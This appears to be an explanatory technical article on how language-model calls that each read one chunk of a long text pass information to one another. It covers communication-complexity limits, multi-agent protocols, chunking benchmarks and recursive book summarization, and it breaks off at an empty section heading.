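# Passing information between language models that each read one chunk of a long text

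## Why readers of separate chunks need to share information

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. It processes text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, puts a million tokens at roughly 750,000 words. A model call is one request to a model and its reply. The request and reply together must fit in the model's context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so if a second call needs something from the first, a program has to copy it into the second request.

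When a text is too long for the model's context window, or too long for the model to read well, a common remedy is to cut it into contiguous chunks, each short enough for one call. Each chunk goes to a reader (some papers say "worker"), a model call that receives that chunk plus whatever other calls have passed to it. A last call, the manager, produces the answer from what the readers passed on, without receiving the full text. The state is the information that reaches a reader from chunks it is not given.

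Some facts can be learned only by combining information from two or more chunks. Readers that share no information miss these facts, called cross-chunk dependencies, even if each reads its own chunk perfectly.

### A story in four chunks

A short invented story shows how differently questions fare when a text is cut up.

| Chunk | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | On Monday Tomas Brandt, the clerk at a station's left-luggage office, puts a violin case on shelf 14. Several strangers buy tickets at the next window, among them a passenger with a bandaged hand, who is going to Ghent. One train comes in late. |
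| 2 | Brandt falls ill and gives the office keys to Ines Vidal. Two trains come in late. |
| 3 | Ines Vidal rents a room above the bakery on Mill Street. The violin case disappears. Every train is on time. |
| 4 | Police arrest Ruth Amsel for the theft. Amsel turns out to be the passenger with the bandaged hand. One train comes in late. |

Chunk 1 contains the whole answer to the shelf question (where Brandt put the case), so a manager only has to pick the one useful reply out of four.

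In the train count, the question is how many trains came in late. No chunk contains the answer, four, but each reader can count its own late trains without help and the manager can add up the subtotals. The result depends on what the readers are told to do. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, the system in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has each reader return the two smallest numbers in its chunk. If each returned only its second-smallest, the final answer could be wrong.

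The street question is where the person who took over the keys lives. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it takes several facts, each needed to find the next. Chunk 2 identifies the person as Vidal and chunk 3 gives Vidal's address, but nothing in chunk 3 shows that the address is relevant. If the third reader receives a note that Vidal has the keys, it can easily answer the question.

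The ticket question asks where Ruth Amsel was travelling. A note from earlier chunks helps only if the first reader wrote down the destination of a stranger with a bandaged hand, and nothing in chunk 1 suggests that this stranger matters more than the others in the queue. This is an example of late relevance, where an early detail matters only because of something read later. Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemReread* that readers often discard such details as noise, and that searching old notes cannot recover details that were never written down.

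### The general form

Most designs are variations on one formula, which Li, Yeh and Li (2026), in *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents*, write out for readers that work in order. Cut the text into chunks $c_1, \dots, c_T$, let $q$ be the question, and let $m_t$ be the state after chunk $t$. Then

$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, c_t, q), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T,$$

where $f$ is a model call that reads the old state and the new chunk and writes a new state. The manager answers from $m_T$ and $q$ alone. Anything missing from $m_T$ is missing from the answer, unless the model happens to have learned it in training.

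A needed fact can therefore be lost at two points. It may never enter the state (a failure of capture), or it may enter and then be lost in a later update (a failure of retention). A fact from chunk $t$ has to survive $T-t$ further updates. "Shelf 14" has to survive three, and in a text of two hundred chunks it would have to survive 199.

Every design makes four choices, each of which changes some part of the formula.

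The readers can work in sequence, with each one waiting for the state from the previous chunk. They can also work in parallel, where they all start with an empty state and the manager receives $T$ separate reports. Working in parallel is faster, and it is enough for the shelf question and the train count. It works poorly for the street question unless the manager can go back to the readers and ask about Ines Vidal by name.

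A reader may get the question $q$ before or after it reads the text. If it gets $q$ first, it can keep a small state and ignore most of the chunk. Otherwise, the update becomes $f(m_{t-1}, c_t)$, and the state has to serve questions that nobody has asked yet. Even a good summary of chunk 1 would probably leave out the shelf number. But a state built without a question can be reused for many later questions, whereas one built for the shelf question is useless for the train count.

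The update can rewrite the state or only add to it. A running summary is rewritten after each chunk to cover everything so far, and a fixed-size memory, which is a block of text with a token limit, is also rewritten. Both stay short, but each rewrite can lose information. Other methods append a gist, a short compression of each stretch of text, and keep the gists in order. Appending erases nothing, but the state grows with the text, and any detail that a gist omitted is still missing. For some questions, the state also has a proven minimum size, however capable the readers are.

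Finally, a state can be reversible, meaning that it keeps a route back to the original text, such as a page number or a searchable copy, so that a later call can recover a dropped detail. This matters most for the ticket question, because a reader that finds the name in chunk 4 may need to go back to the queue in chunk 1. Software agents face the same choice when a long session fills the context window. The usual remedy has been to compress the session into a summary repeatedly. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI notes that each compression can drop details such as why a fix failed. The company introduced an option for its coding agent to keep notes across windows and search the earlier windows.

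### Padded multi-hop tests

To compare designs, researchers need long texts with questions whose answers they can check. Writing such questions about whole books is slow, so many studies lengthen short texts that already have questions. They usually start with HotpotQA, a 2018 collection of questions that typically require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The supporting passages would fit in a single model call, so researchers add passages from unrelated articles until the text reaches the length they want.

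Ji and colleagues padded HotpotQA with filler to about 40,000 tokens for training, then tested on a similar collection, 2WikiMultiHopQA, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. They used 5,000-token chunks, so the longest version has about 200 chunks, nearly all of them filler. Li and colleagues used RULER-HQA, a padded version of HotpotQA that runs from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. Because only the amount of filler changes and the questions stay equally hard, a falling score measures the effect of length.

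The filler is also a weakness of these tests, because a reader that has the question can safely discard almost all of it. In a novel or a case file, most passages bear on one another, so this would be risky. Padded tests are also a poor measure of counting, and a model can answer some of the questions from its training because they come from Wikipedia. These tests fairly measure whether a system can preserve a few facts across a lot of irrelevant text, but they favor designs that keep only what looks relevant.

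### Why chunking persists when windows hold a million tokens

In late 2026, million-token windows are common. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, The News reported in November in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) lists Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as having windows of about the same size. The story above would fit in such a window thousands of times. Most books would fit too, but some material is still too long, such as a large archive or the log of an agent that has run for weeks.

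Cost is one reason to split a text anyway, though a weaker one than it used to be. According to TrustList, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but above 272,000 input tokens the whole request costs double for input and one and a half times as much for output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the earlier model, lists the same threshold and multipliers. Reading 900,000 tokens in one call thus costs $14.40 for input alone. Nine calls of 100,000 tokens cost $7.20 for input, plus less than a dollar for output if each reader passes on 2,000 tokens and does no lengthy reasoning first.

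Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same base prices, $8 and $40, but Anthropic bills long requests at its standard rate on every model with a million-token window. Splitting the text into nine chunks therefore saves no money unless the readers are cheaper models than the manager. The cost argument for splitting is even weaker when users ask repeated questions about the same text, because both companies charge far less for text that the system has already processed and stored. On Fable 5.2 that rate is $0.20 per million tokens, so rereading the same 900,000 tokens for another question costs 18 cents.

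The difference in price reflects a difference in computation. In the standard architecture, attention, which relates each token to the others, takes work proportional to the square of the text's length. Cutting a text of length $L$ into $n$ equal chunks reduces that part of the work from $L^2$ to $n(L/n)^2 = L^2/n$. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes its chunk-reading model as cheaper than one long read because the model is smaller and its windows are shorter, but does not formally measure the saving.

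Accuracy is the other reason, though models improved a good deal on it within the year. In a common test, the model must retrieve particular items from among several similar ones, or "needles", hidden in a long text. Buntz reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 26.3% on an eight-needle test at a million tokens. By September, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The best current models therefore hardly need chunks for the shelf question.

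Combining facts is harder than finding them. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others, mostly on texts of 128,000 tokens, well within their context windows. Several did well on the easier versions of the tasks, but all scored much lower as the tasks became harder. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), models that read a document directly were less accurate on longer ones. Truncation could not explain this, because accuracy fell for models with million-token windows as well as for one with a 128,000-token window. *Trained Agentic Context Management* distinguishes retrieval, where frontier models score near the maximum on the standard test, from aggregation over many items, where they do not. The train count is a simple example of aggregation.

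These tests mostly used models that stronger ones have since replaced, so the losses may be smaller today. *WildTrace* (2026), which uses documents with naturally occurring trails of evidence, found a gradual decline with occasional recoveries at greater lengths, rather than a drop at a fixed length. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that even in short tests of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 used evidence near the middle of the text least.

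Whether chunking does better depends on what it loses in turn. Xu and colleagues split that loss into parts. Take the score of a chunked system as a fraction of the ideal score and call it $\rho_{\text{sys}}$. Then

$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The first factor is how well an ideal manager could do with perfect reports of limited length, so it falls when the task depends on connections between chunks that the reports cannot convey. The second compares the actual manager with the ideal one on those perfect reports. The third falls as the readers' mistakes do more harm. Better models can raise the second and third factors, but only a better scheme for passing information can raise the first.

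Xu and colleagues also prove that chunking beats a single long read beyond some length, provided that the single read's loss, defined as $-\log$ of its relative score, grows faster than linearly with length and the loss per chunk stays bounded. In their experiments, the scores of GPT-4o and other 2024 models fell steeply past tens of thousands of tokens. The assumption of faster-than-linear growth looks too strong for newer models. On the padded 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, Ji and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 72.7% at 8,000 tokens and 25.8% at a million. In logarithmic terms, the loss only about quadrupled while the length grew more than a hundredfold.

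At a million tokens, the longest length tested, a model with 4 billion parameters beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion and read the whole text in one call. The small model read 5,000 tokens at a time, rewrote a fixed-size memory as it went, and scored 39.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led at every shorter length, including 512,000 tokens, where it scored 40.6% to the small model's 35.2%. The comparison is not quite even, because the small model was trained with reinforcement learning to read this way. Still, the results suggest that multi-hop questions are best handled in one call when the model can manage the length, and that chunking helps at extreme lengths or when a much smaller model has to be used.

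Longer context windows do not remove an older reason for splitting texts, which is to let people check the work. This reason comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, where researchers worried about tasks too large for a person to check. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI proposed breaking such tasks into pieces small enough for people to do or judge, and training models to imitate people on those pieces. OpenAI tried this on whole books in 2021, with a model that summarized short passages and then summarized the summaries, so that a person could judge each step without having read the book. But splitting a text also hides the rest of it from whoever is working on a piece, whether a person or a model.

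## How much information has to cross between chunks

Depending on the question, a model may need to know very little about the chunks it cannot see, or nearly everything in them. One bit is enough for some questions, however long the text, but for others the state passed between models has to grow in proportion to the text's length. Better prompts and better models cannot remove this requirement, because a state of a given size can take only a limited number of values.

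The limits come from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to answer a question when each holds part of the input. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain how this applies to reading in one pass. If a program can answer a question by reading a text once with $s$ bits of memory, one party can run it on the first half of the text and send the memory contents to the other, who resumes the program on the second half. This answers the question with a message of $s$ bits. So if a question can only be answered with a long message, any one-pass reader needs at least that many bits of memory to answer it. The same argument works at every boundary between chunks.

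### Questions that need only a few bits

Suppose the question is whether the number of late trains was even or odd. The state is one bit, which a reader flips if its chunk has an odd number of late trains. The full count needs more bits, but 20 are enough to count to a million.

To find the second-smallest number in a list, each reader only needs to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, because at most one number in the whole list is smaller than the answer. By the same reasoning, finding the $K$-th smallest takes $K$ numbers per chunk. This keeps replies short when $K$ is small, but it saves nothing for the median. In a list of a million numbers cut into ten chunks, $K$ is 500,000 for the median, so every reader would have to return its whole chunk. If the manager can query the readers repeatedly, finding the median takes far less communication. In each round, the manager proposes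 a value and each reader replies with how many of its numbers are below it. About 20 rounds are enough to find the median among a million possible values.

A small change in a question's wording can greatly change how much information has to be passed on. To count the *different* passengers who pass through the station, a reader has to recognize those who come back, so it needs some record of everyone so far. The lecture notes prove that an exact count of distinct items needs memory proportional to the number of possible items or the length of the input, whichever is smaller. This holds even for a program that may be wrong a third of the time. An estimate within a few percent needs only logarithmic memory.

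Finding how often the most frequent passenger appears also takes a lot of memory in the worst case, even if an error of 20% is acceptable. But in that proof's hard inputs, nobody appears more than twice. A small memory is enough to find names that make up a large share of mentions, so a reader should be able to identify the main character of a novel easily.

### Details that matter only later

Suppose an early chunk records whether each of $n$ passengers went to Ghent. A later chunk names one of them, and the model reading it must say whether that passenger went. Computer scientists call this problem INDEX. An early reader holds a string of $n$ bits, a late reader holds a position $i$, and the late reader must output the bit at position $i$ after one message from the early reader.

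The message needs $n$ bits if the answer must always be right. With only $n-1$ bits, there are $2^{n-1}$ possible messages for $2^n$ possible strings, so two different strings must produce the same message. Those strings differ at some position. A late reader that needs the bit at that position gives the same answer for both strings, so it is wrong for one of them.

Allowing mistakes helps less than one might hope. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reproduces a short proof from David Woodruff's course notes. Let each bit be a fair coin flip, and let the late reader be wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each position, where $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The message must then carry at least $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ bits of information about each position, where $H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$.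 The coin flips are independent, so these amounts add up:

$$|m| \ge n\,(1 - H(\varepsilon)).$$

To be right 99% of the time, a model reading a later chunk needs a message of at least $0.92n$ bits. The minimum is $0.53n$ bits for 90% accuracy and $0.08n$ bits for two-thirds accuracy. All three minimums grow in proportion to $n$.

If the late reader could go first, it would send the position, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and get one bit back. For a million passengers, the exchange would take 21 bits instead of a million. This is why giving readers the question before they read helps so much, but it helps only if the question identifies the detail. In the ticket question, the first reader can't tell that Ruth Amsel's name matters. Late relevance is therefore an INDEX problem even when the readers have the question from the start.

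The same limit can apply to checking a text for contradictions. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) is about programs that read a list of constraints once. In its lower-bound proofs, the early constraints encode a string of bits, and the later ones are chosen so that the answer reveals one of those bits.

If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token in a text memory carries at most 17 bits, so a 1,000-token memory carries at most 17,000 bits. A ledger recording which of 1,000 shelves holds each of 10,000 cases contains about 100,000 bits if every placement is equally likely. Storing it would take nearly 6,000 tokens even in a perfect code, and far more in ordinary English.

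These worst-case results assume that the details are independent and that any of them might matter later. In a real story, a bandaged hand is more likely to matter than the color of a ticket, and a good reader can use that to choose what to keep. But no reader can keep a short state that is sure to contain the answer to every possible later question.

### Chains of facts in the wrong order

The street question in the story was easy because the order of its facts meant that only Ines Vidal's name had to cross a boundary. If chunks 2 and 3 were swapped, the reader with the address would lack the information needed to identify it as the relevant one, so it would have to pass on every address in its chunk.

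The formal version is pointer chasing. Two parties each hold a table with $n$ entries, each pointing to an entry in the other table. They start from a fixed entry in one table and have to find the entry reached after $k$ steps. If the party with the starting entry speaks first, they can take turns announcing the next entry. This takes $k$ messages and about $k \log_2 n$ bits, so four steps through tables of 1,000 entries take about 40 bits.

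If the other party has to speak first and the two still get only $k$ messages, they need to exchange many more bits. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) cites the classic result that for any fixed $k$, the number of bits grows at least in proportion to $n$, and uses it to show how many reasoning steps a simplified transformer needs to follow such a chain. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) gives a simpler proof that protocols without randomness need at least $n/8$ bits.

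More conversation removes the penalty for a bad order, but a long chain still requires a lot of communication. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* that even with unlimited rounds, the parties must exchange on the order of $k \log(n/k)$ bits, so taking turns is close to optimal.

A single pass through a text allows one message across each boundary, always in the same direction, and each further pass allows another. Each pass can resolve at least one more link of the chain, so $k$ passes are always enough, even with a state that holds little more than the latest name. A reader with such a small state needs all $k$ passes if the facts appear in exactly the reverse order.

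The relevant $n$ is the number of facts that could plausibly belong to the answer, which may be much smaller than the number of facts in the text. If a chunk mentions only two addresses, a reader told that the question is about an address can write down both. This is another reason padded tests can overstate how well a small memory works. The filler is long but may contain few plausible candidates.

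### Three patterns of communication

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to many readers working at once. It represents a system as a graph in which each node is one agent at one time step. An edge leads to the same agent's next step when the agent writes a token of its own reasoning, and to another agent when it sends a token. One agent, the manager, gives the answer.

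They then define three measures. *Depth* is the length of the longest path through the graph, which represents elapsed time. *Size* is the number of nodes, or the total computation. *Communication* is the number of nodes that send a message, so a broadcast to everyone counts once. In the table, $N$ is the length of the input, $w$ is the number of agents, and the entries omit constant factors.

| Task | Depth | Size | Communication |
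|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value stored under a given key | constant | $w$ | constant |
| State tracking: follow a sequence of changes | $N/w + \log w$ | $N$ | $w$ |
| $k$-hop question: follow $k$ facts in turn | $k$ | $wk$ | $k$ |

In a recall task, every agent searches its own chunk, and the one that finds the answer reports it. The claim that communication stays constant assumes that the other agents send nothing. In the detailed version of the proof and in the experiments, however, each of them returns a "not found" token, so in practice the manager's input grows with the number of chunks.

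Parity is the simplest case of state tracking. If four agents split the string 11100100 into two bits each, they compute the parities 0, 1, 1 and 0. Agent 1 sends its result to agent 2 while agent 3 sends its result to agent 4, and each receiver adds the two parities modulo 2. Agent 2 then sends its total to agent 4, which adds it to its own and outputs 0, since the string contains four ones. Three messages in two rounds are enough. With 1,024 bits and 32 agents, the depth is roughly 37 steps instead of 1,024. Every agent except the last has to send something, because a single bit anywhere can change the answer.

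The same tree works for harder kinds of state tracking if each agent reports what its chunk would do to *any* starting state. Suppose a text describes swaps among five balls in five bins. An agent in the middle does not know where the balls are when its chunk begins, but it can report the combined effect of its swaps. There are 120 possible effects, so seven bits are enough to specify one. A chapter of a novel could start from far too many situations for an agent to report its effect on each, which is an argument for reading the chunks in sequence.

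In the worst case, adding agents does not reduce the depth needed to answer a $k$-hop question, because the facts may alternate between two agents. In the best protocol, the manager broadcasts one step of the question, the agent with that fact replies, and the manager uses the reply to form the next step. This works like pointer chasing with the right party starting. The order of the facts in the text no longer matters, because the manager can ask about any chunk at any time.

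Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that no task can get faster with more agents while its communication stays constant. If a fixed number of messages is enough however finely the text is cut, the text can be cut until each agent holds a single token. Each agent then has only a few tokens to process, so the system finishes in a fixed number of steps. But a single transformer with some extra layers can carry out all those computations at once as it reads, then write out a few tokens to replace the messages. One agent can therefore do the task in constant depth, so adding more agents doesn't make it faster.

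Depth in this model counts the tokens agents write but not the time they take to read their input. Splitting a long text can still save wall-clock time on recall, because agents process shorter inputs faster.

To test the theory, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, two open-weight models from 2024. A program routed the messages, and prompts assigned each model its role. The tests therefore show whether models can carry out a good protocol, but not whether they would find one themselves. The baseline was a majority vote among eight model calls, each given the whole input.

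In the needle test, the 8B model had to search a long run of essays for a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco. The vote got worse as the text grew, while accuracy with 2,000-word chunks stayed level. On parity of strings of 16 to 512 bits, the tree of agents was the most accurate method, and its lead grew as the strings got longer. On questions with 4 to 20 hops, repeated questioning generally beat the vote, most clearly with 500 facts and many hops. At four hops the vote sometimes won, probably because each round of questioning adds another chance of error.

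Their analysis of parity shows how quickly such errors build up. If each call is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a tree of $M$ calls is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^M}{2}.$$

With 256 bits and four inputs per call, $M$ is 85. Although each message needs only one bit, an error rate of 1% per call makes the final answer wrong 41% of the time, and even a rate of 0.1% makes it wrong 8% of the time.

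In the original Chain of Agents, the workers run in sequence, each receiving the previous one's output. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues list it among systems whose workers run in parallel, and in the recall and parity tests they label "Chain of Agents", the workers report separately to a manager. Their test with swapped balls does use a sequential version. They argue that the systems they list merely move the bottleneck to a manager with too many reports to read. That criticism fits parallel workers but not the original chain, whose manager receives only the last worker's output.

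### Measuring the loss from chunking

These proofs cover tasks with exact definitions. For summaries or questions about a novel, nobody knows the minimum state, so researchers have to infer from scores how much splitting the text hurts performance. The formula from Xu and colleagues in the previous section, which multiplies a task term, an aggregator term and a model term, is one way to break down this effect.

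Suppose perfect reports of the allowed length would let an ideal manager reach 90% of the ideal score. The actual manager gets 95% of that from the same reports, and the readers' mistakes multiply the result by 0.80. The system then scores $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.684$ of the ideal. Perfect readers would raise this to 0.855, and making the manager perfect too would raise it to 0.90, the limit set by the task term.

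Xu and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the trivial regime, all losses are small. In the "silo effect" regime, the task term dominates because the answer depends on connections that the reports leave out. In the "brain fog" regime, the main problem is that models make more mistakes on long inputs, and chunking should help most here.

The experiments covered six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens, with parallel readers and chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. For each task, the table compares the score from one call on the whole text with the score at the best chunk size. Scores run from 0 to 1.

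| Task | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the $K$-th smallest or largest number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Questions with four options | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarize a book | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
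| Name a masked character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Chunking helped on five of the six tasks. On the number task, GPT-4o mini with chunks beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 when reading everything in one call. The comparison slightly favors chunking because the best chunk size was picked after seeing the scores. The models are also from 2024.

The exception was naming the masked character, where a model has to work out who is speaking from how the characters talk to one another. The best chunked scores were only just below those for one call, but one call also did badly. The effect of chunk size is stronger evidence. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.04 with 1,000-token chunks, 0.07 with 16,000-token chunks and 0.17 with 64,000-token chunks, as one would expect if the clues are spread across the script.

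One remedy is to let neighboring chunks overlap. This can keep together a passage that a boundary would otherwise split, but it doesn't help connect two clues 50,000 tokens apart. With Llama 3.1 70B, an overlap of 1,000 tokens left the character score unchanged at both chunk sizes tested. With 16,000-token chunks, it lowered the score on open questions from 0.63 to 0.54 and raised the summary score from 0.24 to 0.25.

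Xu and colleagues did not measure the three terms directly, because that would take perfect reports and an ideal manager, which nobody has. As a proxy for the task term, they used the difference between the chunked results and those of a single call. But a single call also does worse as the text gets longer, so the proxy mixes that effect with the task term. The formula is true by definition, because the intermediate scores cancel, so it cannot be evidence that any one term dominates.

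Their proof that chunking must eventually win assumes that a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with input length, and their own scores only partly support this. Doubling the input from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens multiplied the loss by about 20 for Llama 3.1 70B on the lookup task, but by only 1.8 for GPT-4o on the number task. Random guessing scores 0.25 on a question with four options, so the loss of a model that at least guesses has an upper limit. Chunking does overtake a single model for some models and tasks, but not in general.

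### Scoring how much a document's parts depend on each other

It would be useful to know before splitting a document whether splitting will hurt. Guo, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decomposition*, propose a score for this, the Document Context Dependency Score (DCDS). They cut a document into $N$ chunks of 512 words and ask GPT-4o mini whether understanding chunk $c_i$ requires something from an earlier chunk $c_j$. This could be a piece of information, the referent of a word such as "he", or a premise of an argument. The judgment $E(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score averages it over the three chunks before each chunk:

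$$\text{DCDS} = \frac{1}{N-3} \sum_{i=4}^{N} \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} E(c_i, c_{i-j}).$$

GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators on 84.6% of pairs. Guo and colleagues then compared the score with how well several long-context methods did relative to one call on the whole document. The table shows two of the methods, sequential Chain of Agents and ReadAgent, both run with GPT-4o mini. ReadAgent keeps a gist of each page and rereads selected pages before answering. The DCDS values come from a sample of 20 documents per dataset.

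| Dataset | DCDS | Average tokens | Chain of Agents | ReadAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (novels and film scripts) | 0.97 | 29,837 | −22.1% | −0.9% |
| Qasper (research papers) | 0.97 | 5,026 | −12.8% | −1.5% |
| MultiFieldQA (mixed documents) | 0.93 | 7,119 | −16.8% | −4.6% |
| MuSiQue (assembled passages) | 0.55 | 16,269 | +27.5% | +1.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (assembled passages) | 0.40 | 7,475 | +28.2% | −5.3% |

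Guo and colleagues report that these methods help less when a document's parts depend more on each other. Chain of Agents fits this pattern well, but ReadAgent did worst on the dataset with the lowest dependence score and lost almost nothing on the novels. One possible reason is that ReadAgent can return to the original text, so it can still recover a connection missing from the gists.

A more basic problem with the explanation is that most documents in three of the five datasets would not have been split at all. Guo and colleagues gave Chain of Agents segments of 8,192 words, and the average document in those three datasets is shorter than that. The 28% gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA and the 13% loss on Qasper must then come largely from something else, such as using one call to extract the evidence and another to write the answer. The two datasets with low scores also consist of separate passages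 put together for testing, so a low score may mainly indicate that a document contains a lot of irrelevant text.

To test the cause more directly, Guo and colleagues shuffled the chunks of NarrativeQA documents. The gap between a single call and the other methods narrowed. They attribute this to the single call losing an ordering that the other methods had hardly used. This is better evidence than the comparison across datasets. But shuffling every chunk lowered the DCDS only from 0.965 to 0.928, so the score depends very little on whether a story is in order. It is also calculated over only about the previous 1,500 words, so it doesn't capture the long-range dependencies that large chunks break.

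Guo and colleagues use the score in a router called CoDaR, which sends documents that score below a threshold to the long-context method and the rest to a single call. They set the threshold separately for each dataset, using 20 examples. With Chain of Agents, CoDaR raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 47.6 to 50.0. With ReadAgent, choosing at random did slightly better than CoDaR.

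A simpler rule would probably have done as well as the router. Using one call for the three datasets with high scores and Chain of Agents for the other two would average 51.7 on the paper's main results, which cover a slightly larger set of documents. The router also needs about 600 model calls to score a 100,000-word book, though only once per book.

Guo and colleagues describe a failure that had little to do with the size of the state, since only one name had to cross each boundary for a correct answer. In a NarrativeQA story, two characters plan a raid on a gang called the Bad Bloods. The plan later turns out to be a feint, and the real target is the Sinsings. The chain of readers recorded the first plan, did not revise it after the twist, and gave the Bad Bloods as the final target.

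## Running summaries and merged summaries

The simplest information to pass between models is a summary written without any particular question in mind. Two methods are common for summarizing books. In incremental updating, a model rewrites a single running summary after each chunk. In hierarchical merging, models summarize the chunks separately, then merge those summaries in groups until only one is left.

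A good summary makes sense on its own (coherence), keeps what matters in the text (coverage), and says only what is true of the text (faithfulness). Most tests measure only one or two of these qualities. A summary of the left-luggage story that read "A clerk falls ill and a colleague takes over" would be coherent and faithful, but its coverage would be poor because it omits the theft.

### The two methods step by step

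Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, set out both methods as prompts for a model with no special training. Incremental updating goes as follows:

1. The model summarizes the first chunk.
2. For each later chunk, the model receives the running summary and the new chunk, and writes an updated summary.
3. Whenever the summary exceeds a length limit, a separate call compresses it before the model goes on to the next chunk.

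The compression step is risky because the model has to choose what to cut before it knows how the book continues. If the summary of the left-luggage story reached its limit after chunk 3, the passenger with the bandaged hand would be an obvious thing to cut.

Hierarchical merging works from the bottom up:

1. A reader summarizes each chunk on its own.
2. The program joins consecutive summaries until they fill a prompt, and a model call merges them into one. Later merges can also receive earlier merged summaries as context.
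3. The program repeats the second step on the merged summaries until one remains.

Merging can lose a detail at the first step, when each chunk is summarized. If the reader of chunk 1 leaves out the bandaged hand, later merges cannot connect it to Ruth Amsel.

The methods also differ in how often they rewrite a detail. With 200 chunks merged ten at a time, the number of summaries falls from 200 to 20, then 2, then 1, so a detail from the first chunk goes through four summaries instead of the 200 or more of a running summary. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) similarly argues that merging retrieved passages in a tree limits the number of rewrites to a logarithm of the number of passages, which limits how far errors can build up. But each merge is more drastic than an update because it shrinks about ten summaries to the length of one, while an update can copy most of the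 old summary unchanged.

### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a merging tree in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3 models to imitate summaries written by people, and then to produce summaries that people preferred. The models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, so they split a typical book into about 200 passages of 600 tokens. The models summarized each passage in up to 128 tokens, and usually merged the summaries in three rounds.

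Each reader also received as many summaries of preceding passages at the same level of the tree as would fit. In early tests, this helped, and it worked better than supplying the preceding text itself, which took up too much of the window. But it meant that the readers had to work in order. Only about ten full-length summaries fit beside a 600-token passage, so a reader near the end of a 120,000-token book had summaries of only about the previous 6,000 tokens.

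To test the system, pairs of people read 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

The most frequent and serious complaint was that the models confused characters and credited actions to the wrong person. Many summaries read like lists of events, gave too much weight to early material or missed the main point. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

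Some of these errors come from splitting the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. He is inviting her to dance, as the rest of the chapter makes clear, but the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may become important only later, and with themes such as growing resentment, where each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

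Errors in lower-level summaries carried over into the merged ones. The training did little to prevent this, because people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. A merged summary that accurately repeated a mistake from a lower-level one could still get a good rating.

Wu and colleagues also measured coverage by having a second model answer questions about books and films from the summaries alone. Its answers overlapped more with the correct ones when it used the summaries from just before the last merge (a score of 21.0) than when it used the final summary (18.5). In a check of 100 questions, the final summaries contained the correct answer to 10, compared with 29 when every reader knew the question in advance.

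### Coherence errors in 100 books

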